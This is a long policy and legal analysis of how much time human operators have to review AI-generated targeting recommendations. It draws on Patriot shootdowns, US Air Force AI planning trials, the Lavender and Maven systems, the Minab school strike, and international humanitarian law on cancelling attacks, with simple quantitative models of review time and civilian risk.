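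These people were mostly handling rifles or enduring physical hardship. A Patriot operator sits at a console, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about air defence. The effect probably runs in the same direction there, because a crew that believes a missile is coming at it is under stress too.

Two older American experiments come closer to the operator's job. In the first, published in 1995, Patriot operators judged aircraft that appeared one at a time and behaved partly like friendly aircraft and partly like hostile ones. The same facts led to different decisions depending on their order. Misleading information affected decisions more when it came early, because operators held on to their first impression and discounted what came later. In a real Patriot battery, the operator's first impression often comes from the computer's label.

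The second experiment, from 1993, put trained naval officers through six 18-minute air defence scenarios. Although they had radar emissions, flight schedules, intercepted conversations and responses to radio warnings, and far more time than a real missile attack allows, they ignored base rates, overlooked how reliable each source was, and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusion. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

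### What the Air Force's trials measured

The US Air Force has produced the most prominent recent figures on how quickly people work with AI in military tasks. They come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week trials in which software companies build tools alongside the crews who will use them.

In DASH 2, held in summer 2025, the task was to match weapons to targets. A general told The War Zone that the software proposed ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while crews took about 16 minutes to propose three. Not all ten would have worked. For example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. The official account, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that the software generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, but the general's numbers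 put the ratio at about three. The two figures may measure different things.

According to a Department of Defense release on the same trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people. At about 300 solutions per problem, reviewing each for five seconds would take 25 minutes per problem, longer than the crews needed to make their own plans. The software would therefore have to rank the solutions and show only the top few, so the ranking would largely determine which ones a person judged. The release adds that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90%.

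DASH 3, in September 2025, used harder problems, such as planning long-range attacks that also needed refuelling, cyber support and routes around air defences. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. This compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance, and Air Force training does not usually cover such a scenario, according to *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The simulation did not fully include the weather, so staff fed in its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore not good evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake they made in DASH 2.

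Even so, the gap is large, and later trials point the same way. In May 2026 the Air Force held a follow-up called MASH. Its director told reporters that early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed", though the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). After another DASH trial, in which a Space Force officer led the crew, the laboratory's lead scientist said that well-designed software could "free up an operator's cognitive resources" (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*).

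All of these trials tested how quickly people and machines make plans. None of the published results show how often a person with only a few seconds catches a bad plan, but some of the participants' comments are relevant. An American lieutenant in DASH 3 started out sceptical, came to trust the tools, and described some of their output as "about 80% solutions". That trust seems healthy if the lieutenant has several minutes to fix the other 20%, but it could easily become automation bias if there are only five seconds to approve or reject a plan.

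The trials suggest a way to give operators more time. If software cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, a commander could use some of the 18 minutes saved for review. The commander could also use the time to attack more targets, and Air Force officials have talked mainly about speed and executing several kill chains at once.

### How much of the decision is the operator's

If an operator nearly always does what the machine recommends, it is natural to ask how much of the decision is theirs. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure it. They compare how uncertain the final action is before and after someone learns the machine's output:

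human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the action (attack or don't attack) and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. For an event with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known. The human share is therefore 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the output makes no difference to it.

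If a machine recommends attack half the time, and the operator follows it in 95% of cases whether or not it recommends attack, then attacks happen half the time and the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, there is still a 5% chance that the operator does the opposite, which leaves about 0.29 bits of entropy. The operator's share is therefore about 0.29.

| How often the operator follows the machine | Human share |
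|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

Operators who can only veto have less influence. If this operator rejects 5% of the recommended attacks but never starts an attack the machine advised against, the share falls to about 0.14.

Douer and Meyer also calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do, given how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. In their example, the human share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at this as the human, and close to zero when it is three times as good. When the two are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60% if both are accurate and between 60% and 80% if both are poor. The share can also rise when the operator weighs mistakes very differently from the machine's designers, for instance because the operator cares much more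 about not hitting civilians. A rational operator then relies less on the machine, even if it is more accurate.

A low share therefore doesn't show that an operator was lazy. When the machine is accurate, the best policy is usually to follow it, and an operator who does so carefully gets the same score as one who clicks "approve" without looking. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not by itself give the human much influence. They warn that calling operators responsible for outcomes they barely affected may expose them to unjustified legal liability.

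A serious objection to the measure is that it counts random error as responsibility, because it measures how unpredictable the operator's action is given the machine's output, whether or not the operator used any judgment. An operator who presses the wrong key in 5% of cases scores 0.29, the same as one who spots a real mistake in 5% of cases. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, as the last row of the table shows, because the machine's output still predicts the action perfectly.

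Time pressure could lower the score if operators rely more on the machine, or raise it if they make more slips. Douer and Meyer's model leaves time out, as they acknowledge, so it gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who must veto an attack to stop it. That may be right with unlimited time, but an operator who has three seconds and does nothing prevents the attack in the first case and allows it in the second.

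The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much influence an operator had over one attack. It is more useful to the people who design or buy a system, who shouldn't describe the operator as a safeguard if tests show a human share of 0.02.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

To address the shortage of time, ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds between recommendation and attack, with an exemption for defences against incoming munitions. A commander who waived the rule would have to notify Congress, as existing law requires for covert action and some cyber operations. ARI also sees a benefit in shifting the burden of justification, since anyone who wanted a weapon to attack without human review would need a waiver or an exemption.

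The five-second figure comes mainly from research on driving. According to ARI, people who take back control from an automated car need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which the gains get smaller. Five seconds is in the middle of that range.

The driving study that ARI cites gives less support for five seconds than this suggests. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu and colleagues (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Their accuracy in placing the cars levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A person needs to judge speed for projecting, the third level of awareness, so by this evidence five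 seconds would cover part of the first level and little else.

The comparison with drivers is loose in other ways as well. Drivers look at a familiar kind of scene through a windscreen, while a weapons operator often sees symbols that a computer has already labelled. Drivers can brake lightly and look again, but an operator can't fire a weapon by degrees. Some differences favour the operator, who may have trained on the display for years and followed the target for several minutes. The driving research supports the claim that one or two seconds is too short for a fresh judgment, but it can't show that five seconds is enough.

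ARI's other source is a 2011 study of combat identification, in which people became markedly worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. ARI treats ten seconds as the point where waiting starts to have real disadvantages. But the participants had old information, while an operator who studies a live display for ten seconds still has current information at the end. The study therefore doesn't measure how thinking for longer affects accuracy.

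ARI's own argument also implies that five seconds is too little. ARI describes windows of ten seconds or less as too short for an operator to process a recommendation and override it, and gives the Patriot shootdowns as examples. It responds that five seconds is the least that makes judgment possible, and that operators would also need training and better displays. That is a fair defence of five seconds as a start, but a much weaker one if a court or commander later treats five seconds as sufficient.

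The five-second minimum could well become the standard in practice, because it gives designers a number to build to and commanders a number they can show they have met, although ARI stresses that the services could require longer where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. Approvals in Gaza that reportedly took about 20 seconds, four times the minimum, would have complied. Timing an approval also doesn't show whether the operator used the time to look at anything. If an operator were investigated, the defence could argue that the operator complied with the statute, and the prosecution could argue that Congress had judged five seconds long enough to notice the mistake.

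Another problem with the exemption is that it depends on what the target is, and that is often what the operator has got wrong. In both the Kuwait and the Gettysburg shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at incoming missiles, so they would have claimed the exemption. The rule would help most where nobody mistakes the target for an immediate threat, for example when an operator approves a vehicle or a building from a list.

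The objection about tempo is weaker in just those cases. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of their campaign against Iran. Spending five seconds on each would have taken one person 83 minutes, and the forces had 24 hours and many people. One operator spending five seconds on each of a hundred attacking drones would need more than eight minutes, which is clearly too long. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to the drones, since a drone that explodes on impact is both an aircraft and a munition. Congress would have to decide that in the text, because a crew can't decide it while under attack.

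### Whether more human time would help

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear, and that decades of psychology have shown that no such soldier exists. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for example, wants a human to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to stop the attack. Heller thinks a person in combat will rarely have full awareness of the target area, however much time they have to deliberate.

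Slow decisions can also go wrong. In August 2021, American forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before striking it with a drone, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, saying that the military expected an attack from a car of that make in that place and that operators disregarded signs that didn't fit, such as people moving around unexpectedly in the compound. The crews in DASH 3 had 19 minutes and still produced workable plans less than half the time.

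Training doesn't seem to solve this. Heller cites reviews for the American and Canadian militaries that found that teaching people about their biases, or telling them to take more care, made little difference. Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions helps somewhat but leaves much of the bias in place, which limits how much the threat of legal punishment can improve hurried judgments.

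Heller would therefore have people decide earlier, an idea he takes from Cummings. In "meaningful human certification", people choose a lawful target or type of target and confirm that the weapon can attack it at least as reliably as a soldier could. They do this before the fighting, when they can still think slowly, compare options and argue with each other. Nobody then has to veto individual shots during battle.

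People also make mistakes when they have time to think, and a machine built on their decisions repeats those mistakes whenever the same conditions recur. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were written with no enemy missile on the way, yet they matched a Tornado coming in to land. The people who certify a weapon also can't see the particular street or aircraft it will encounter. Proving that people judge badly under pressure doesn't prove that a given machine would do better. That machine has to be tested in the conditions where it will fight. Heller's forecast that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers may be right, but it isn't evidence about the systems operators use now.

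Certification and a last human check can also work together. Douer and Meyer find that people add most when they have information the machine lacks or can do something better than it can. That information could come from a flight schedule, a second camera or a radio call to the next battery. With one of these, an extra five or thirty seconds may be enough for an operator to catch a mistake. An operator who has only the machine's label and score will probably reach the same answer after thirty seconds as after five.

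## Approving lists of targets produced by AI

The time pressure on people who approve targets from a list produced by software comes mostly from the chosen pace of attacks. A command post or a warehouse will usually still be there in an hour. If reviewers get only seconds for each target, it is usually because someone has decided how many targets to attack and how many people will check them.

### From data to a ranked list

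The Maven Smart System, which American forces used against Iran, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a commander asks for a type of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and gets a list ranked by strategic importance. For any target on the list, the software suggests which unit is best placed to attack, from which direction and with what munition. After the strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work.

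According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites tend to come instead from a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has built up over decades. Maven has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. These two jobs call for different checks, because catching a bad summary requires somebody to open the original document.

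Israel's Lavender system reportedly looked for a set of characteristics and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many they matched. Someone then has to choose the cut-off score for the target list. Lowering it adds people who match less well than those already listed, so the software is probably wrong about them more often. These people need the most checking, but adding them makes the list too long to check.

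The person approving a target typically sees a name or place, a label, perhaps a score, and a proposed method of attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that militaries are also bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians, so the estimate of that harm may come from software too. The approver may not see why the target got its label, how old the information is, or what another analyst wrote about it in a different database.

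People approving targets also can't easily tell whether the software is working in conditions like the ones it was trained on. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Russia or Germany but could report the same confidence. ARI wants Congress to require a standard document for each system, listing its training data and known failures, before the Pentagon buys it. The document would mostly help the people who write the review rules, because someone with hundreds of targets to approve won't read it.

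### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known figures on review time come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system had, at its peak, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why it had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

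The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have caught any women among them but none of the men. Another weakness, according to Fortune (2024), was that the system's dataset included some civil defence workers, and the check would not have caught a male civil defence worker with a high score.

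A tracking system called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. According to Abraham's sources, the bombing sometimes came hours later, and officers did not always check again that he was still there. One source described strikes that killed the family when the target was not there. If hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, officers often had time for a much longer check than 20 seconds, which undermines the excuse that they had to decide quickly.

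The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It did not deny that Lavender exists, according to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*. But its reply does not settle how long people spend on each decision, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

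Since 2024, the military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10% still rest mainly on the officers' accounts. Fortune could not verify those accounts because Abraham did not name the officers. Later articles sometimes make the evidence sound stronger than it is. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Gault (2026) writes that the Israeli military told journalists it had not vetted the lists thoroughly, but the linked source is Abraham's article, which attributes the claim to the unnamed officers. A consistent account from six insiders is serious evidence, but it isn't an official admission, and the 20 seconds is one officer's description of their own habit.

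Subject to that caution, the table shows how much time a longer check would have taken. The last column assumes 50 reviewers who each work eight hours a day.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | With 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Half a day |
| 2 minutes | 1,233 hours | 3 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 15 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 46 days |

Forty-six days is a long time in a war, but 200 reviewers would need less than twelve days. The army could also have reviewed only the 411 most important people on the list, spending half an hour on each in the same 206 hours.

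According to Fortune, the officers explained their haste by saying that the list was very long and most of the people on it were of low importance. This doesn't justify the haste very well, because the army loses little by waiting a day to find out whether a minor figure is a militant at all.

### Maven in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. By a White House count that Klare cites, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 defence industry targets. That is an average of about 340 a day. On the first day they struck more than 1,000, reportedly ten times as many as the military could process before it had Maven, according to Just Security.

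The Pentagon credits the software with much of this speed. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley (2026) also says in *Written Statement for the Record* that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. Albergotti says that hours or days of planning were reduced to minutes. All three claims could be right if they refer to different steps, since searching a database may take seconds while coordinating the aircraft for a large raid takes hours. None of the three figures measures how long a person spent examining a target.

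At half an hour per target, reviewing an average day's targets would have taken 171 hours, or about 22 people working eight-hour shifts. The first day's targets would have taken 500 hours, or 63 people. Requiring two reviewers to check each target independently would have doubled the hours and the number of reviewers. Stanley's statement puts the number of Maven users at over 50,000, so even the 63 reviewers needed on the first day would have been about one user in 800.

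These figures are rough. A reviewer needs training and access to recent images, and half an hour may be too little for a building on a crowded street. Some targets move and would be gone before the review ended. For fixed sites, though, the United States very likely could have found enough reviewers.

The retired general David Deptula suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a war with China, however, could involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. Spending half an hour on each of 20,000 targets would take 1,250 reviewers working eight hours a day, and the enemy might well be attacking their headquarters and cutting their communications. Time pressure would then come partly from the enemy, as it does in air defence.

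### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people by some counts and more than 170 by others, most of them children. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public (2026).

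The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off from the base and given three public entrances. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that the nearby watchtowers were gone, there was a sports field on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as a military target. The code was therefore nine to thirteen years out of date. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command then reportedly produced the strike coordinates without checking the code against current images or intelligence.

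The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them, but the people preparing the attack missed it because the systems involved were not connected. According to later reporting in Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. That would be worse for the commanders, because the information would have reached people who could have acted on it. As of July 2026, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

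AI's role in the mistake is less clear than either side tends to suggest. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it human error. Albergotti's sources agree, and say the base would have been selected long in advance from Central Command's old list. However, Klare reports that, according to the command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list and had been added without adequate human supervision. Klare still calls AI's role unclear. These accounts are consistent if people supplied the wrong label and the software copied it into a new list, but nobody has shown publicly that this happened. On the evidence so far, AI did not misidentify the school as a barracks, but it may have helped spread the error faster.

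Reviewers in the Minab case had more than a few seconds to look at the target. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally go over such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison here. A reviewer with only the old label and a recent photograph had little reason to be suspicious. An internet search would have been more useful than another hour with the photograph, because the school had had an online presence for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

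Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Using AI for verification could work well, because software can fairly easily compare thousands of old and new images, a tedious task for people. But it would help little if the software relied on the same outdated database as the target list.

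### The September 2026 hearing

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The hearing was apparently the one listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The five witnesses at that hearing came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

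Their central warning was that operators who approve strikes may not have time to check what the targeting software gives them. Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of the same coverage, adds that a meaningful choice also requires enough information and enough authority. An operator can have some of these without the others. According to the officers, the people approving Lavender's names had the authority to refuse but took very little time and saw almost none of the underlying information. At Minab, reviewers probably had hours or days, but the crucial information was in another system.

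Lenta.ru also relays the point that a faster process makes it harder to establish afterwards whether the operator distinguished a military target from a civilian one. A log that records only a click and a time can't show whether the operator was careful, which should worry operators as well as victims.

The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon. Its case is clearest in Stanley's statement from May. Before Maven, Stanley says, analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, then pieced together the results from eight separate screens. Software that takes over the watching should leave them less tired and better able to judge. Stanley describes the tools as built to "amplify human judgment". This is a reasonable answer to the worry about overloaded analysts, but it doesn't address the witnesses' main concern, because the statement sets no minimum review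 time and gives no figure for how long reviews took in Iran.

### More checking or more attacks

Commanders can use the time that software saves to check targets or to attack more of them, as with the planning tools in the DASH trials. Critics fear that they will mostly attack more targets. Laurent Gisel, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross's legal team on warfare, told Gault that armed forces now create targets faster and more often and then attack them sooner, which puts human control at risk.

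The time saved may be enough for both. Suppose an analyst used to spend five hours assembling the file on a target and half an hour checking it, and software cuts the assembly to ten minutes. With the same staff and working hours, the time left for checking each target depends on how many more targets there are:

| Number of targets | Time left to check each one |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 5 hours 20 minutes |
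| 8 times as many | 31 minutes |
| 10 times as many | 23 minutes |
| 30 times as many | 1 minute |

In this example, the number of targets could rise eightfold before anyone had to check them less carefully. The reported tenfold increase in Iran therefore doesn't prove by itself that review collapsed. But the example assumes that the analysts who no longer assemble files check targets instead. If they leave or move to other work, the critics are right at a much smaller increase. A staff with 50 hours a day for checking would have 30 minutes per target for 100 targets, but only three minutes for 1,000.

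The evidence on staffing mostly favours the critics. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. They also said the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. That may leave a more junior person answering for the approval. The Pentagon was therefore cutting back work meant to find civilians near targets as the software made it possible to attack more targets.

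However, Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, supports using AI in target selection because there is more data than people can read, according to Task & Purpose. Going back to slower software would not have corrected the label on the school, but a good automatic comparison of images might have. When processing is slow, analysts who spend all day assembling files have no time to check whether an old file is still accurate.

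The most useful evidence would be the records of the review itself: how long each target was open on a reviewer's screen, which sources the reviewer looked at, and how old the newest image was. The rejection rate would also be useful. If 10% of a list is wrong and reviewers reject 2% of it, they approve at least four-fifths of the mistakes. Automation bias could explain a low rejection rate, but only a comparison with the true error rate can show whether the reviewers missed mistakes or the list was good.

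An armed force could also test its reviewers by putting known mistakes in a practice list, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and counting how many they catch in 20 seconds, five minutes and half an hour. It should run the test with and without access to a second source, because Minab suggests that access may matter more than time.

For a real campaign, investigators would need to know how many hours people spent on review each day, how many targets there were, and how many strikes were mistaken. If faster processing leaves more time for checking, mistakes per thousand targets should not rise on the busiest days. The Minab strike came on a day with about three times the average number of targets, which fits the critics' view, but a single strike can't establish a rate. The investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the attack,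 so they could find out how many reviewers were on duty that day and what information those reviewers had.

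## When circumstances change after the decision

Someone who spends half an hour checking a target learns only whether an attack would be lawful at the time of the check. The weapon may strike a few seconds later if it is an interceptor, or over an hour later if it is a cruise missile. In Gaza, bombs reportedly fell hours after the alert that prompted them. During the delay, a street can fill with people or a fighter can go home, and the operator may be unable to do anything about it.

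### Control between decision and impact

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2021) treats an action as a path from a decision to its consequences. A person's control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to have its effect and on the uncertainties it meets on the way. In Devitt's example, an expert archer senses that the wind is changing and shoots during a lull, while a novice shoots rashly and lacks the skill to guide the arrow to the target. Once the arrow is in the air, neither can do anything about a gust.

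The expert's control therefore consists of what they do before the shot, and the same is true of an operator who launches a weapon that nobody can divert. A data link lets the operator keep some control during the flight, but only if they keep watching. Devitt borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, by which people know something only if they would stop believing it if it weren't true. An operator who sees an empty courtyard, launches and looks away will go on believing it is empty whether or not someone walks in, so by Nozick's test they no longer know that it is empty, even if it is.

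Better guidance doesn't solve this. Devitt imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to its planned course, and compares it to a Tomahawk cruise missile. Such a weapon carries out a person's intent, but the person isn't controlling it. After an hour's flight, it is still carrying out the intent that person had at launch.

### What can change

| Event | Effect on the attack | How the operator might find out |
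|---|---|---|
| Civilians arrive | The target is still lawful, but the expected civilian harm may now be excessive | By watching the area |
| The target leaves | The weapon may hit only a home or a street | By watching the target |
| The target surrenders | Nobody may attack that person any longer | By watching closely enough to see the gesture |
| The identification proves wrong | The target was never a lawful one | Usually from someone else |
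| The military advantage disappears | An object such as a bridge may stop being a lawful target | Usually from headquarters |
| The link fails | The law is the same, but the operator can no longer see or stop the attack | From the console |

When an identification proves wrong, nothing has changed at the target, so watching the screen may not reveal the error. It may also not reveal that a target has lost its military advantage. An object counts as a military target only if attacking it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Attacking a bridge that an enemy column needs on Monday may offer no advantage on Wednesday, when the column has gone another way, but the bridge looks the same from the air on both days. In both cases, the operator depends on other people for this information.

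Someone has to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses its communications link. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If its communications fail and only the camera is left, it may have to withdraw. If it continued instead, the operator could not abort the attack after the link failed, and might not have expected to lose that option then. But if the drone withdrew, an enemy could stop attacks by jamming its communications.

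Surrender is harder to recognise from a distance. According to Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, attacking people who have surrendered is banned because there is no military need to attack them. Under Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I*, people who surrender must clearly express their intention, do nothing hostile and not try to escape. The article protects those whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as being out of the fight. A pilot several kilometres up can hardly recognise a raised hand, but the operator of a small drone hovering over a trench often can. If a soldier surrenders while a missile is in flight, legal exposure depends on whether anyone can still divert it.

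The case is harder when a soldier surrenders beside comrades who keep fighting. The comrades are still lawful targets, and the Protocol's proportionality rule mentions only harm to civilians, so it gives an operator little guidance on how heavily to weigh the surrendered soldier's life.

### A model of civilians arriving

How much the length of the delay matters can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose that civilians enter the danger area at random, independently of each other, at an average rate λ. Divide the time t into n very short slices. The chance that someone arrives in a given slice is about λt/n, so the chance that nobody arrives in any of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). The chance of at least one arrival is therefore:

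1 − e^(−λt)

With an average of one arrival every ten minutes, the chance is about 5% over 30 seconds and 95% over 30 minutes.

If the operator keeps watching, notices every arrival at once and can abort until 10 seconds before impact, only an arrival in the last 10 seconds comes too late to abort. The chance of one is about 1.7%, whether the flight lasts 30 seconds or 30 minutes. But on the 30-minute flight, an operator who aborts every time someone arrives would call off about 19 attacks in 20, because someone will almost always arrive before the last 10 seconds.

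| Chance that a civilian is there at impact, if the attack goes ahead | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches, or nobody can abort | 4.9% | 95% |
| The operator notices every arrival and can abort until 10 s before impact | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| As above, but the operator needs 5 s to notice and react | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The operator reacts at once but misses one arrival in ten | 2.0% | 27% |

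Missing one arrival in ten barely changes the risk over 30 seconds, but over 30 minutes it raises the risk sixteenfold, to 27%. That figure is probably too high, because an operator has more chances to notice someone who stays in view. Still, a long flight with a data link is about as safe as a short one only if the operator watches almost perfectly, and people are bad at watching a quiet screen for half an hour.

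The model assumes that people arrive independently and at a constant rate, and that nobody leaves. Real streets are busier at noon than at three in the morning, and a first explosion may bring rescuers or drive everyone away. A train can bring a hundred people at once, so a small chance of one such arrival can mean a lot of expected harm. The model also includes only people who arrive, not those who were indoors when the operator first looked. An arrival doesn't automatically make the attack unlawful, since that depends on how much harm the attacker expects and on the military advantage. In most places the arrival rate is a guess, although a drone crew that has watched a street for an hour could estimate it by counting arrivals.

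### The duty to keep checking and to stop

Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, including after the operator approves an attack or launches a weapon. Article 57(2)(b) requires cancelling or suspending an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

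The clause on verifying targets applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, but the clause on cancelling doesn't specify who must act. The natural reading is that it binds anyone able to stop the attack, including a pilot or operator who had no part in choosing the target, because that person is often the only one who can see what has changed. A commander who learns of a mistake has the same duty. But when several people share this duty, each may assume that another will stop the attack.

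The better reading is that a change "becomes apparent" when a reasonably attentive person in the operator's place would have noticed it. That person must be assumed to have the same small screen, the same other tasks and the same few seconds. An investigator who pauses the video and zooms in is therefore not testing what that person would have noticed. A narrower reading, on which a change becomes apparent only when the operator actually notices it, would reward operators for looking away, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care.

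Information can also be apparent to one part of an armed force but not to another. If an analyst in another building sees a child, the state arguably has the information and may be in breach, but an operator who hasn't heard from the analyst can't act on it.

In the final seconds, the law expects an operator to do only what is feasible. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, said the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is "high but not absolute". With eight seconds left, an operator can press an abort button or steer towards an empty field, but can't phone headquarters or reassess whether the attack is proportionate. Before launch, though, somebody can choose the empty field, assign a second person to watch the edges of the picture, and agree on a word that stops the attack. If nobody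 did, the operator may truthfully say that stopping wasn't feasible, but the commander would have to explain why.

The committee added that a failure in a small number of cases doesn't necessarily make precautions inadequate if they worked in a very high percentage of the others. That is a sensible way to judge a set of procedures but not one operator, because a good record in a thousand earlier attacks doesn't justify continuing the next one when a bus has just driven into view.

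### The train on the Grdelica bridge

At about 11.40 am on 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said that the bridge was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A passenger train with five carriages, travelling from Belgrade to Ristovac, was crossing the bridge. The first bomb cut the second carriage in half. The person controlling the bombs saw that the bridge was still standing, chose a new aim point at its other end and released another bomb. The train had slid forward, and the second bomb also hit parts of it. At least ten people died and at least 15 were injured.

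General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told reporters the next day that the pilot had been staring at the aim point on a screen about five inches across and saw the train "with less than a second to go". By then, he said, the bomb was locked on and the pilot could not dump it. He showed the cockpit video to support this account. Months later the Frankfurter Rundschau reported that the video had run at three times its real speed, according to Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000). A NATO spokesman said analysts sped up the tape because they had so much to watch each day.

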